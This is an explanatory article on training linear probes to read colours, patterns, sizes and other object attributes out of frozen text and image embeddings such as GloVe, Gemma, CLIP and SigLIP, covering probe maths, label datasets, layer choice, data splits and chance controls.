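# Recovering colours, patterns, sizes and other attributes from text and multimodal embeddings with linear probes

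## What it means to read an attribute out of an embedding

An embedding is the list of numbers, usually several hundred long, with which a model represents a word, a text or an image. The part of the model that turns the input into this list is its encoder. The values are a by-product of training on some other task, such as filling in missing words. No position in the list has a label such as "yellow" or "striped", and the values look like noise to a human reader. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings to find out what information they contain. It tests whether a weighted sum of the values predicts an attribute, which is a property that people can name and label, such as being red, having stripes or being small.

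Researchers keep the encoder frozen, so its weights (the parameters set by training) do not change. They run labelled words or pictures through it, store the embeddings and train only the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers at many points of a network, and made sure that taking a reading never influenced the network. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, go back further, to neuroscientists who were decoding what a person sees from brain scans in the early 2000s.

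### Text-only models, CLIP and models that write

Some embeddings come from models trained only on text, so anything these models encode about the colour of lemons comes from text. GloVe computes one vector per word from counts of how often words occur together, so "lemon" has the same embedding in every sentence. BERT, a text encoder that learns by predicting masked words, gives a word a different embedding in each context.

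CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also learns from images. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In each step, the encoders embed a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The program then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs. The text encoder turns a caption of any permitted length into a single vector by taking the top layer's output at the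 marker that closes the text, rescaling it and projecting it into the shared space.

CLIP's text encoder can also be used without the image encoder. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compares it in this form with BERT and similar models on purely textual tasks. The comparison is interesting for colours and shapes because CLIP's text encoder takes only text as input but was trained with images.

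CLIP can only compare an image with a text, whereas other vision-language models (VLMs) write answers. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual construction, in which a vision encoder, often CLIP's, feeds a large language model through a bridge module that may be no more than a few small network layers. Researchers can probe the vision encoder, the output of the bridge or any layer of the language model, so the claim that "the VLM encodes colour" is incomplete unless it specifies which.

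### The probe and its score

For a yes-or-no attribute the probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in the embedding, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid converts w·x + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the attribute applies. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for examples with the attribute and low for the others.

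Suppose a probe trained on "is yellow" for two-dimensional embeddings has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and the encoder places "lemon" at (1.0, 0.3) and "coal" at (0.1, 0.9). For "lemon", the sum is 2 × 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77. For "coal", the sum is 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.2, which gives 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies "lemon" as yellow and "coal" as not yellow. All points with p = 0.5 lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. The vector w is perpendicular to this line and points towards the yellow side. The calculation works the same way for an embedding of 512 numbers, but the line becomes a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in 512 dimensions.

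Each attribute has its own probe. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025), which compares text-only, image-only and multimodal encoders, fitted one logistic regression for each of 278 attributes of everyday objects. For ratings on a scale, such as how strongly people associate an object with brightness, it dropped the sigmoid and used linear regression. A probe that chooses one colour out of ten takes the form that Alain and Bengio used, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector being probed. Each colour has its own row of weights in W, and the ten probabilities add up to 1.

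With CLIP, a researcher can obtain the weights without fitting anything. Radford and colleagues embed the names or descriptions of the classes with the text encoder and use the resulting vectors as a linear classifier for images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) accordingly treats text prompts as linear probes. Because w then comes from the text encoder rather than from labelled examples, a prompt can fail on an attribute that a fitted probe would recover from the same image embeddings.

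Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a poor score for most attributes because most objects lack them. Imagine 100 object names of which 10 stand for yellow things. A probe marks 12 names as yellow and is right about 6. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, is 6/12 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of the truly yellow things that it finds, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

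F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55.

This probe makes six false alarms and misses four yellow objects, so its accuracy is 90%. A rule that always answers "not yellow" is also 90% accurate, but it finds no yellow objects, so its F1 is 0. Calling everything yellow also gives a low F1, because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Oneata and colleagues use F1 as their main score for yes-or-no attributes, after subtracting the score a probe would get by chance.

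### Why the probe stays linear

A larger neural network would often predict more than a weighted sum, but its success would be hard to interpret, because a powerful enough network can compute the attribute from whatever the embedding contains. A linear probe can only weigh and add, so it succeeds only if the encoder has already represented the attribute in a usable form. Ivanova and colleagues recall that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful decoder might identify an object from the signals in the eye, since they contain all the information needed, even though the retina itself does not recognise objects.

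Alain and Bengio make the same point with two versions of a photograph of a lion, one shown as a picture and the other as a dump of the file's raw code. The dump holds more information, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion in time to run. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no layer of a network can add information about the input to what it receives from the layer before. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the picture, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The improvement must therefore come from how the layers arrange the information.

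There is also evidence that strong probes learn some things themselves rather than reading them from the embedding. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels, which a probe can predict only by memorising them, and compared the score on this control with the score on a real linguistic task. Linear probes and the closely related bilinear ones showed the widest gap between the two scores. But on the harder task of predicting links in a sentence's grammatical tree, small neural networks were the most accurate, so some of that information was present but a linear probe could not recover it.

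In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the preference for weak probes. If probing means estimating how much information an embedding carries about a property, they argue, researchers should always choose the best-performing probe because it gives the tightest estimate. They then prove, under a mild assumption, that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a property as the original sentence does. This result somewhat weakens their advice for attribute tests. If the amount of information is the same for any encoder that keeps sentences apart, researchers can't use it to distinguish a good encoder from a bad one, and must instead measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of that ease, which a linear probe measures crudely.

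A weaker argument for linear probes is that they approximate what the next layer of the network could pick up. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from layer to layer in language models are not linear, so the approximation is loose. Often, researchers use linear probes because attribute datasets are small. Oneata and colleagues could not train larger probes without severe overfitting, although they cite earlier work in which small neural networks did better than logistic regression. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is missing from the embedding. For example, if yellow things sat in two opposite corners of a square and everything else in the other two, the embedding would perfectly determine whether something was yellow, but no straight line could separate the two groups.

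The expectation that such cases are rare is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its common form, it claims that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their activations. In the toy example, w is such a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. The hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every feature, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are represented as directions has many supporting cases and is almost impossible to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses rather than one.

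Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and a case they review shows why the feature matters. Probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the pieces were instead labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy on the same network rose to 99%. A low score for colour or size may likewise reflect the choice of labels as much as what the embedding contains.

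### Stated and implied attributes

The same formula can test two different things, depending on the input and where the labels come from. In the caption "a blue cylinder and a red cube", the colour of the cube is a stated attribute, and the probe tests whether it can still be recovered after the encoder has turned the caption into a single vector. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, run this test by training a separate probe for each object to predict its colour from the embedding of the whole caption. This is harder than detecting which words are present, because an embedding that recorded only the presence of "blue", "red", "cube" and "cylinder" would not show which colour goes with the cube.

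An implied attribute is one that the text does not mention but its subject typically has, such as yellow for "banana". The label has to come from people's reports of what bananas are like, and if the embedding predicts it, the encoder must have learned the connection in training. Reporting bias is a known handicap for text-only models here. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted, so a corpus may refer to yellow bananas less often than their number in the world would suggest. Alper and colleagues test implied colours without a trained probe, by finding which colour word a model rates as the best fit for a blank before the noun.

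The phrase "a blue banana" states one colour, blue, and implies another, yellow. A probe trained on captions and another trained on object names alone could return different answers for it, each correct by its own labels. Images raise a similar problem, because a probe that returns "yellow" for a picture of a banana may be detecting either the typical colour of bananas or the colour of the pixels. For this reason, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, turn photographs grey before they probe for an object's typical colour.

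Chen and colleagues call an attribute that passes such a test "linearly accessible", a deliberately modest term. A probe that correctly predicts "is yellow" for words outside its training set may be detecting fruit rather than yellowness. Oneata and colleagues raise this doubt about their own probe for "tastes good", whose positive examples are all food. A high score also does not establish that the model uses the attribute to produce its output. A probe could recover the banana's colour from a direction that no later computation uses. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so its success is, as Belinkov stresses, a correlation.

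## Where the attribute labels and the vectors come from

A probe for "is yellow" needs a list of yellow things, a list of things that are not yellow, and an embedding of each thing. Researchers usually take the lists from datasets that psychologists and computer-vision researchers built for other purposes, so what a probe can show depends on the questions the datasets' creators originally asked.

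### Labels for words

The usual source for implied attributes is the McRae feature norms of 2005, which list the properties that people associate with everyday concepts. Participants read the name of a concept and wrote down its properties. The norms cover 541 concrete objects and 2,524 features. According to *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013), the makers of the McRae norms split compound answers, so that "has four wheels" also counts as "has wheels", and kept a feature only if at least 5 of 30 participants had produced it for that concept.

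Devereux and colleagues built a newer set of norms by a similar method, and their unfinished list for "turtle" shows the effect of such a cut-off. Of 30 participants, 23 wrote that a turtle has a shell, 8 that it is green, 5 that it has four legs, 4 that it has a tail and 2 that it has a head. A cut-off of five keeps the shell, colour and legs but removes the tail and head. A listed feature is therefore good evidence that people associate it with the concept, but a missing one may only mean that few people thought to write it down. The choice of concepts also affects how many positive examples a feature has. The dandelion is the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" has only one positive example. Devereux and colleagues added the daisy, the buttercup and others to avoid this.

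Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain based componential semantic representation*, avoided most gaps by asking about nearly every attribute for every word. Participants rated 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 dimensions of experience, with about 29 usable sets of ratings per word. Four of the dimensions are colour, pattern, large and small. For nouns, the colour question is whether the thing has a characteristic or defining colour, so "lemon" and "coffee" should get about the same score. Individual colours don't have their own scales because Binder and colleagues chose dimensions that correspond to distinguishable systems in the brain, and they thought it unlikely that red things and green things have separate ones. The pattern question has the same form, so it does not separate stripes from spots. A probe trained on these ratings can show that an embedding marks lemons as having a typical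 colour, but not that the colour is yellow. The size scales are more direct, since participants rated how far they think of the thing as large or as small.

### Labels for photographs

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, presents 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes taken from an online tool for identifying birds. Most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, with 15 options for belly colour alone. Others give the bird's size.

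For a test on species names, CUB also has a table with one number for each pair of species and attribute. The readme file on GitHub defines this number as the percentage of the time that a person thinks the attribute is present. A value of 60 for a white belly could mean either that 60% of the photographed birds have white bellies, or that the workers disagreed about a cream-coloured belly that all the birds share. Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more subjective and contain more errors than species labels.

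Researchers can use the percentages as they are or convert them to yes or no with a cut-off. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) used them as they are in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*. They looked for directions in a bird classifier's embedding space without using any labels, then checked them by rank correlation with the CUB scores. One direction ran from black birds to white ones and correlated strongly with the attribute "primary color: white". Some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, a standard training set, and Caltech warns that a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on CUB's test images.

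*Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) introduced Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a dataset of 260,895 everyday objects in 72,274 photographs. Its 620 attributes include colours, materials, shapes, sizes and textures. It has 392,978 positive labels and 534,701 explicit negative ones, which distinguish objects that aren't striped, for example, from objects nobody checked for stripes. Even so, the labels cover less than 0.6% of the 162 million possible pairs of object and attribute. *Vision-language Assisted Attribute Learning* (2023) therefore scores models only on the labelled pairs. It also merges plurals and synonyms, which leaves 591 attributes. The labels are unevenly spread as well. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) found that the median concept has only 94 training examples.

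A VAW label describes one object in one photograph, so it can record that a particular banana is green. Such labels suit probes on embeddings of the photograph or its caption. They are of little use for probes on embeddings of an object's name alone, because the word "car" doesn't refer to a particular car with a particular colour.

### Filling in the missing labels

The McRae norms list teeth as a feature of the tiger but not of the cat. If a researcher treats every missing feature as a negative, the probe learns during training to separate tigers from cats when it should be learning about teeth, and during testing its correct prediction that the cat has teeth counts as a false positive.

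Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to label every combination of concept and attribute. They took the concepts from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 object concepts with photographs of each, so that the same labels could be used for text and image encoders. They took the attributes from the McRae norms, dropped those with fewer than five concepts, and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278. For each pair, they gave GPT-4o a short definition of the concept and asked whether the attribute was a common trait of the concept. This took more than 515,000 queries and cost $127.64.

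They checked GPT-4o's answers against the human norms for ten attributes, one from each category. Recall was 94–100%, so GPT-4o's answers included nearly all the features that people had listed. They also increased the number of positive concepts, from 28 to 335 for "tastes good", from 39 to 83 for "lays eggs" and from 121 to 299 for "is dangerous".

These figures are weaker support than they look. A labeller that answered yes to everything would have a recall of 100%. The new positives should be judged by their precision, which can't be measured against the original norms because a blank there may not mean no. The number of positives also grew partly because the list of concepts grew from 541 to 1,854. As a share of all concepts, "tastes good" rose from about 5% to 18%, but "is dangerous" fell from 22% to 16% and "lays eggs" from 7% to 4%. Some pairs of concept and attribute also have no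 clear answer. Oneata and colleagues give the example of whether a corkscrew is dangerous, and some of GPT-4o's replies were "sometimes", which their software still had to convert to a yes or a no.

Using GPT-4o's labels also risks circularity. If GPT-4o and the model under test have both learned the same false belief from similar text, the probe's output is marked correct when it reproduces that belief, which would favour text-only models over image encoders. The results of Oneata and colleagues don't suggest a large effect. With GPT-4o's labels, the best image encoder, SigLIP (trained on pictures with captions, like CLIP), scored 50.1 and the best text-only model, Google's Gemma, scored 49.8. On Binder's human ratings, Gemma was slightly ahead, with a typical error of 0.67 points on the rating scale against 0.71 for SigLIP. If GPT-4o's labels favoured text models, Gemma should have done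 better against SigLIP on those labels than on Binder's ratings. The two datasets cover different attributes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Comparing model labels with human ones gives some idea of the error. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open language models rate Binder's 535 words on his 65 dimensions. The correlation with human ratings was between 0.61 and 0.74 for single models and 0.77 for their average. In a second experiment, with new ratings from 921 people, the average rating for words without context was 2.18 from the models and 3.23 from people. Models can thus rank words much as people do but rate them too low. When they do, a fixed cut-off would produce too few positives. These figures do not apply directly to GPT-4o, which is larger than the models tested and had a different task. Individual human ratings are not a firm standard either,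 since agreement between single raters was only 0.40 (where 1 is perfect), although the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84.

Kolling and colleagues also showed that the labels depend on context. The average human rating was 3.23 for words alone, 4.23 in sentences written to strengthen the association and 2.67 in sentences written to weaken it. "Knife" suggests harm more strongly in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables. Norms for isolated words average over such differences, and a researcher who needs one vector per word has to do something similar with the embeddings.

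### From a word to one vector

With a static model such as GloVe, the researcher looks up the word's vector, or averages the vectors if a name has several words. Averaging is adequate for object names but not for finding out which object in a caption has which colour, because it ignores word order.

A contextual model produces a vector for every token at every layer. (A token is a word or a piece of one. Gemma splits "aardvark" into "aard" and "vark".) The researcher must choose what text to feed in, which tokens to use and which layers. Oneata and colleagues tried eleven combinations on the version of Gemma with two billion parameters and published the failures along with the successes. The main steps were these, with scores in F1 points above chance:

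| Input | Tokens | Layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | Mean | Input embeddings | 18.8 |
| Word with a space before it | Mean | Input embeddings | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | Mean | First | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | Mean | Last (18th) | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | Last | Last (18th) | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | Last | Mean of 9th to 18th | 49.8 |

Every row uses the same model and labels. The score in the first row is barely above the 15.4 of an image encoder with random weights. GloVe, which is built from word counts, scored 39.1 on this test, so a researcher who had stopped at the second or third row would have concluded that Gemma represents everyday objects less well than GloVe does.

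A single space before the word accounts for 14 points, because Gemma's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space, which is how words normally appear in a sentence. Using only the last token helps because Gemma processes text from left to right. Its vector for "aard" cannot reflect the "vark" that follows, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word.

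DeBERTa, a text encoder that reads in both directions, needed a different method. Its best score, 45.5, came from averaging all the word's tokens over the input embeddings and the first six layers, while the last layer alone gave 31.4. Using the same method for both models would therefore have put one of them at a disadvantage.

GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and a sentence about a lemon may well contain the word "yellow", in which case the probe detects a stated attribute instead of an implied one. Oneata and colleagues tested for this with 50 sentences per word, averaging the tokens in Gemma's last layer. When they told GPT-4o to try to avoid the attributes it had assigned to the concept, the score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8. Direct mentions therefore explain little of the result, although a sentence about squeezing a lemon over fish still hints at its taste. Using 50 sentences instead of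 ten did not improve the result.

Oneata and colleagues chose the recipes for Gemma and DeBERTa using the same scores that they then compared with the image encoders' scores. For the image encoders, they describe only one recipe, an average over the last layer. The extra tuning may account for part of the text models' good results, so the final ranking of models should be read with some caution.

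### Which layer to use

Tikhomirova and Wulff (January 2026) studied these choices on a larger scale in *Where meaning lives*. They probed every layer of ten language models, five bidirectional and five left-to-right, for 58 properties of words, including how frequent a word is, how pleasant it is and how strongly people experience its referent by sight or touch. None of the properties was a particular colour or pattern. They compared three inputs: the word alone, the word in the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and an average over 50 sentences from a large collection of web text. They scored each linear probe by its R², the share of the variation in the ratings that it predicts, minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings.

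Context helped with all 58 properties and raised the median score by 0.112. Averaging over 50 sentences consistently gave the best results, but the fixed question came close with a small fraction of the computation. The choice of layer also mattered less with either kind of context, since large parts of each network stayed within 80–90% of the peak score.

The last layer was never the best, for any property in any model. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that final layers are specialised for predicting words, which may make other information harder to read out linearly. The evidence is strong for models that read from left to right, where under 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. For models that read in both directions, that share depends on the measure. It was 7% after the correction for shuffled ratings, but 30% by plain R². The properties also peaked in a similar order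 across models, with word frequency early and emotional tone and concreteness later.

These findings agree with those for DeBERTa, where the last layer did badly, but less well with those for Gemma, where the last layer came within a point of the best combination. The models, the properties and the treatment of split words all differ. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the tokens of split words in all ten models. Averaging lowered Gemma's score by about four points in the earlier test, so their scores for left-to-right models may be somewhat low.

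## How the probe is fitted and checked against chance

A linear probe usually has hundreds of weights and is often trained on not many more examples than that, so it can do well in training by memorising them. Some attributes, such as the colour of a picture, are also easy to recover without a trained encoder. What a score means therefore depends on how researchers fit the probe, divide the data and choose controls.

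### Fitting the weights

Training adjusts w and b to lower the log loss:

L(w, b) = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

N is the number of training concepts, yᵢ is 1 if concept i has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probe's probability that concept i has the attribute. The toy probe for "is yellow" gave "lemon" a probability of 0.77 and "coal" 0.23. Each word contributes −ln 0.77, so the loss is about 0.26.

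That probe already classifies both words correctly, but its loss can still fall. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary in place, moves the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08, and cuts the loss to 0.09. Multiplying w and b by ten instead cuts the loss to 0.000006. Whenever a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum, and the weights keep growing until the software stops the fitting.

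Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. The common L2 penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 0.01, the toy probe's loss plus penalty is 0.29 for the original weights, 0.19 when they are doubled and 2.50 when they are multiplied by ten. No other multiple gives a lower total than doubling. Chen and colleagues used an L2 penalty. Oneata and colleagues used no penalty and ran the software for up to 1,000 iterations, so the size of their weights may depend partly on when it stopped.

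When an attribute is rare, a probe can lower its loss by giving every concept a low probability. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau et al., 2025) counters this with balanced class weights, which give the positives and negatives equal total weight. For "lays eggs", with 83 positives among 1,854 concepts, each positive would count about 21 times as much as a negative.

### Holding out whole concepts

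Oneata and colleagues divided their 1,854 concepts into five parts, trained each probe on four of them (about 1,483 concepts) and tested it on the fifth. They rotated the parts until each had served as the test set, then repeated this with a new division and averaged the ten scores. They also stratified the parts so that each had nearly the same share of positives. For "lays eggs", every test part contains 16 or 17 positives. A random division could leave one part with so few that one or two concepts would change its F1 considerably.

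In this set-up, each concept is a single vector averaged over its photographs, so no concept can appear in both the training and test sets. That can happen when a dataset has several rows per concept. Chen and colleagues collected up to five photographs for each of 708 object classes, and every photograph of a banana has the label "yellow". If some of these were in the training set and others in the test set, a probe could predict "yellow" by recognising bananas. Chen and colleagues therefore keep all photographs of a class in the same part of the split. At test time, they average the probabilities over the photographs of a class to get one answer. Their other probe, which names the object, cannot use this split because it cannot name a class that is missing from its training data. For that probe, they hold out one photograph per class, which is an easier test.

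Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, measured how much such a leak can inflate accuracy, using 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of waste. Randomly splitting the photographs put 155 of the 172 items on both sides of the split and overstated the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by 15 to 19 points. These were fully trained classifiers, so the figure does not apply directly to probes on frozen embeddings. The best pretrained network reached an F1 of 98.8% on unseen items, which leaves little room for overstatement. But the test was also easier than Chen and colleagues' test, because it held out individual banana peels, for example, but kept the class "banana peel" in the training data.

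Text can also leak between training and test sets. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), which classifies purchase records by their wording, compared splits and found that repeated item texts raised the accuracy of word-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Grouping identical texts in the same split removes only part of this leakage, since near-duplicates and shared brand names remain. Captions generated from templates are especially repetitive, and Koishigarina and colleagues split theirs by combinations of attributes and objects rather than by single captions.

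Concepts have near-duplicates as well. A random split can put "cup" in the training set and "mug" in the test set. Fircă and colleagues applied increasingly strict splits to the same concepts, with 211 attributes and four image encoders. The scores are F1 points above chance:

| Split | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 45.0 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Closely related pairs kept in training | 43.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
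| Concepts with the closest neighbours kept in training | 42.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| Whole clusters held out | 39.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Whole supercategories held out | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 |

A supercategory is a broad group such as containers. Under the strictest split, SigLIP loses 13 points and Swin-V2 loses 18. CLIP also moves ahead of SigLIP, so the ranking of encoders depends on the split. Fircă and colleagues built the clusters from Swin-V2's own embeddings, which may explain some of its loss in the fourth row but can't explain the loss in the last row, where the groups came from human labels. Part of the general decline may also occur because large groups make it hard to keep the same share of positives in training and test data.

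### Why training accuracy means little

If a researcher labelled each of the 1,483 training concepts by tossing a coin, a linear probe on an embedding of 768 numbers could probably still classify all of them correctly. This follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Let C(N, d) be the number of ways of labelling N points in d dimensions as positive or negative such that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. Take any separable labelling of the first N points. If one of its separating boundaries can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labelling yields two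 new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings yield two. This gives

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single point has two possible labels. Starting from there, the rule leads to

C(N, d) = 2 × [B(N − 1, 0) + B(N − 1, 1) + … + B(N − 1, d − 1)],

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

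A bias has the same effect as adding a constant 1 to every embedding, so it raises d by one, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes. For four points in a plane, d is then 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those in which opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ.

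For the probe, N is 1,483 and d is 769. Dividing C(1483, 769) by the 2^1483 possible labellings gives

P = [B(1482, 0) + … + B(1482, 768)] / 2^1482.

This is the probability of getting at most 768 heads in 1,482 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is 741 and the standard deviation is √1482 / 2 ≈ 19.2. With the usual continuity correction, the cut-off is 768.5, which is 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, so P ≈ 0.92.

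The probability depends heavily on the length of the embedding. It is exactly one half when the number of points is twice the dimension, which here is 1,538. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that, for large dimensions, the probability falls almost like a step from near 1 to near 0 as the number of points passes this value. With the same 1,483 concepts, it is practically 0 for GloVe's 300 numbers and practically 1 for an embedding of 1,024.

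Real embeddings and labels both depart from Cover's assumptions. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and prove that fewer labellings are then separable. Real labels, however, are usually easier to separate than coin tosses, because coin tosses make about half the concepts positive and most attributes are much rarer. Separating a few dozen egg-laying animals from the other concepts, for example, is easier than dividing the concepts in half. The figure of 0.92 is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude and does not describe any particular encoder.

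Ratings are even easier to fit. Oneata and colleagues used 155 of Binder's words, so each regression had about 124 training examples and, for most encoders, several times as many weights. A regression with so many more weights than examples can normally reproduce every training rating exactly, even if the ratings are random.

### Controls

Held-out scores also need to be compared with chance. If a probe ignores the embedding and answers yes at random, as often as the attribute occurs, its expected precision and recall equal the attribute's prevalence, and its F1 is about the same. This F1 is 0.18 for "tastes good" and 0.04 for "lays eggs". Oneata and colleagues subtract this kind of chance score from the probe's F1 and call the result F1 selectivity. The baseline is lenient because answering yes for every concept gives an F1 of 0.31 on "tastes good", 12.5 points higher. A small positive selectivity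 is therefore not enough to show that the embedding helped.

The term "selectivity" comes from Hewitt and Liang, whose more demanding version subtracts a probe's score on a random-label control from its score on the real labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, in both training and test sentences. On embeddings from ELMo, a text encoder from 2018, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

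Such high control scores are possible only because most test words also occur in the training data. When researchers hold out whole concepts, the training data doesn't include the test concepts' random labels, so no probe can beat chance on the control task. Control tasks are therefore most useful for photographs and captions in which the same concepts appear in both the training and test data.

A simpler control is to shuffle the training labels and leave the embeddings and test labels unchanged, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with three possible answers were right 69–91% of the time with real labels, depending on the model, and 33.2% on average with shuffled ones. This rules out a scoring error or a metric that gives high scores for guessing the most common class. Shuffling doesn't reveal a leaky split, in which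 photographs of the same object appear in both the training and test sets. A probe that has memorised a false label for "banana" will be wrong about the other banana photographs, because their test labels are still true. Hewitt and Liang's control does reveal the leak, because it uses the same false label in training and testing.

To test whether the encoder's training contributed to the result, which none of the controls above does, researchers run the same inputs through an encoder with random weights. Oneata and colleagues did this with SigLIP and obtained an F1 selectivity of 15.4, compared with 50.1 for the trained version, so about 35 of the 50 points depend on training. The random encoder still scores above zero because its output retains traces of colour, texture and background that the probe can use.

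For some properties, a probe does about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. On drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures of a single large face. A random encoder matched the pretrained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85, but failed on eye colour, which the pretrained encoder recovered only in part. Recovering the colour and size of the main object in a picture is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned anything. The encoders did differ on a harder test that used faces outside the range of the training examples, where R² for size was 0.96 for the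 pretrained encoder and 0.20 for the random one.

This control matters less for object names. If each word had an unrelated random vector, a probe trained on "banana" and "coal" would learn nothing that applied to "lemon". Captions are more like pictures, because the word "blue" is in the input and a probe can recover it from a random network's output. Hewitt and Liang found something similar with parts of speech. A probe on an untrained network above ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Their selectivity differed more, at 20.6 and 31.4, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

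In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) add a control for methods that describe images through named attributes. They replaced CLIP's embedding of each picture with a list of its similarities to attribute texts, then trained a linear probe on that list to predict the picture's ImageNet class. With a large pool of real attribute words, the probe was right 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.1% it reached on the raw embedding. With random strings instead of words, it still reached 65.4%.

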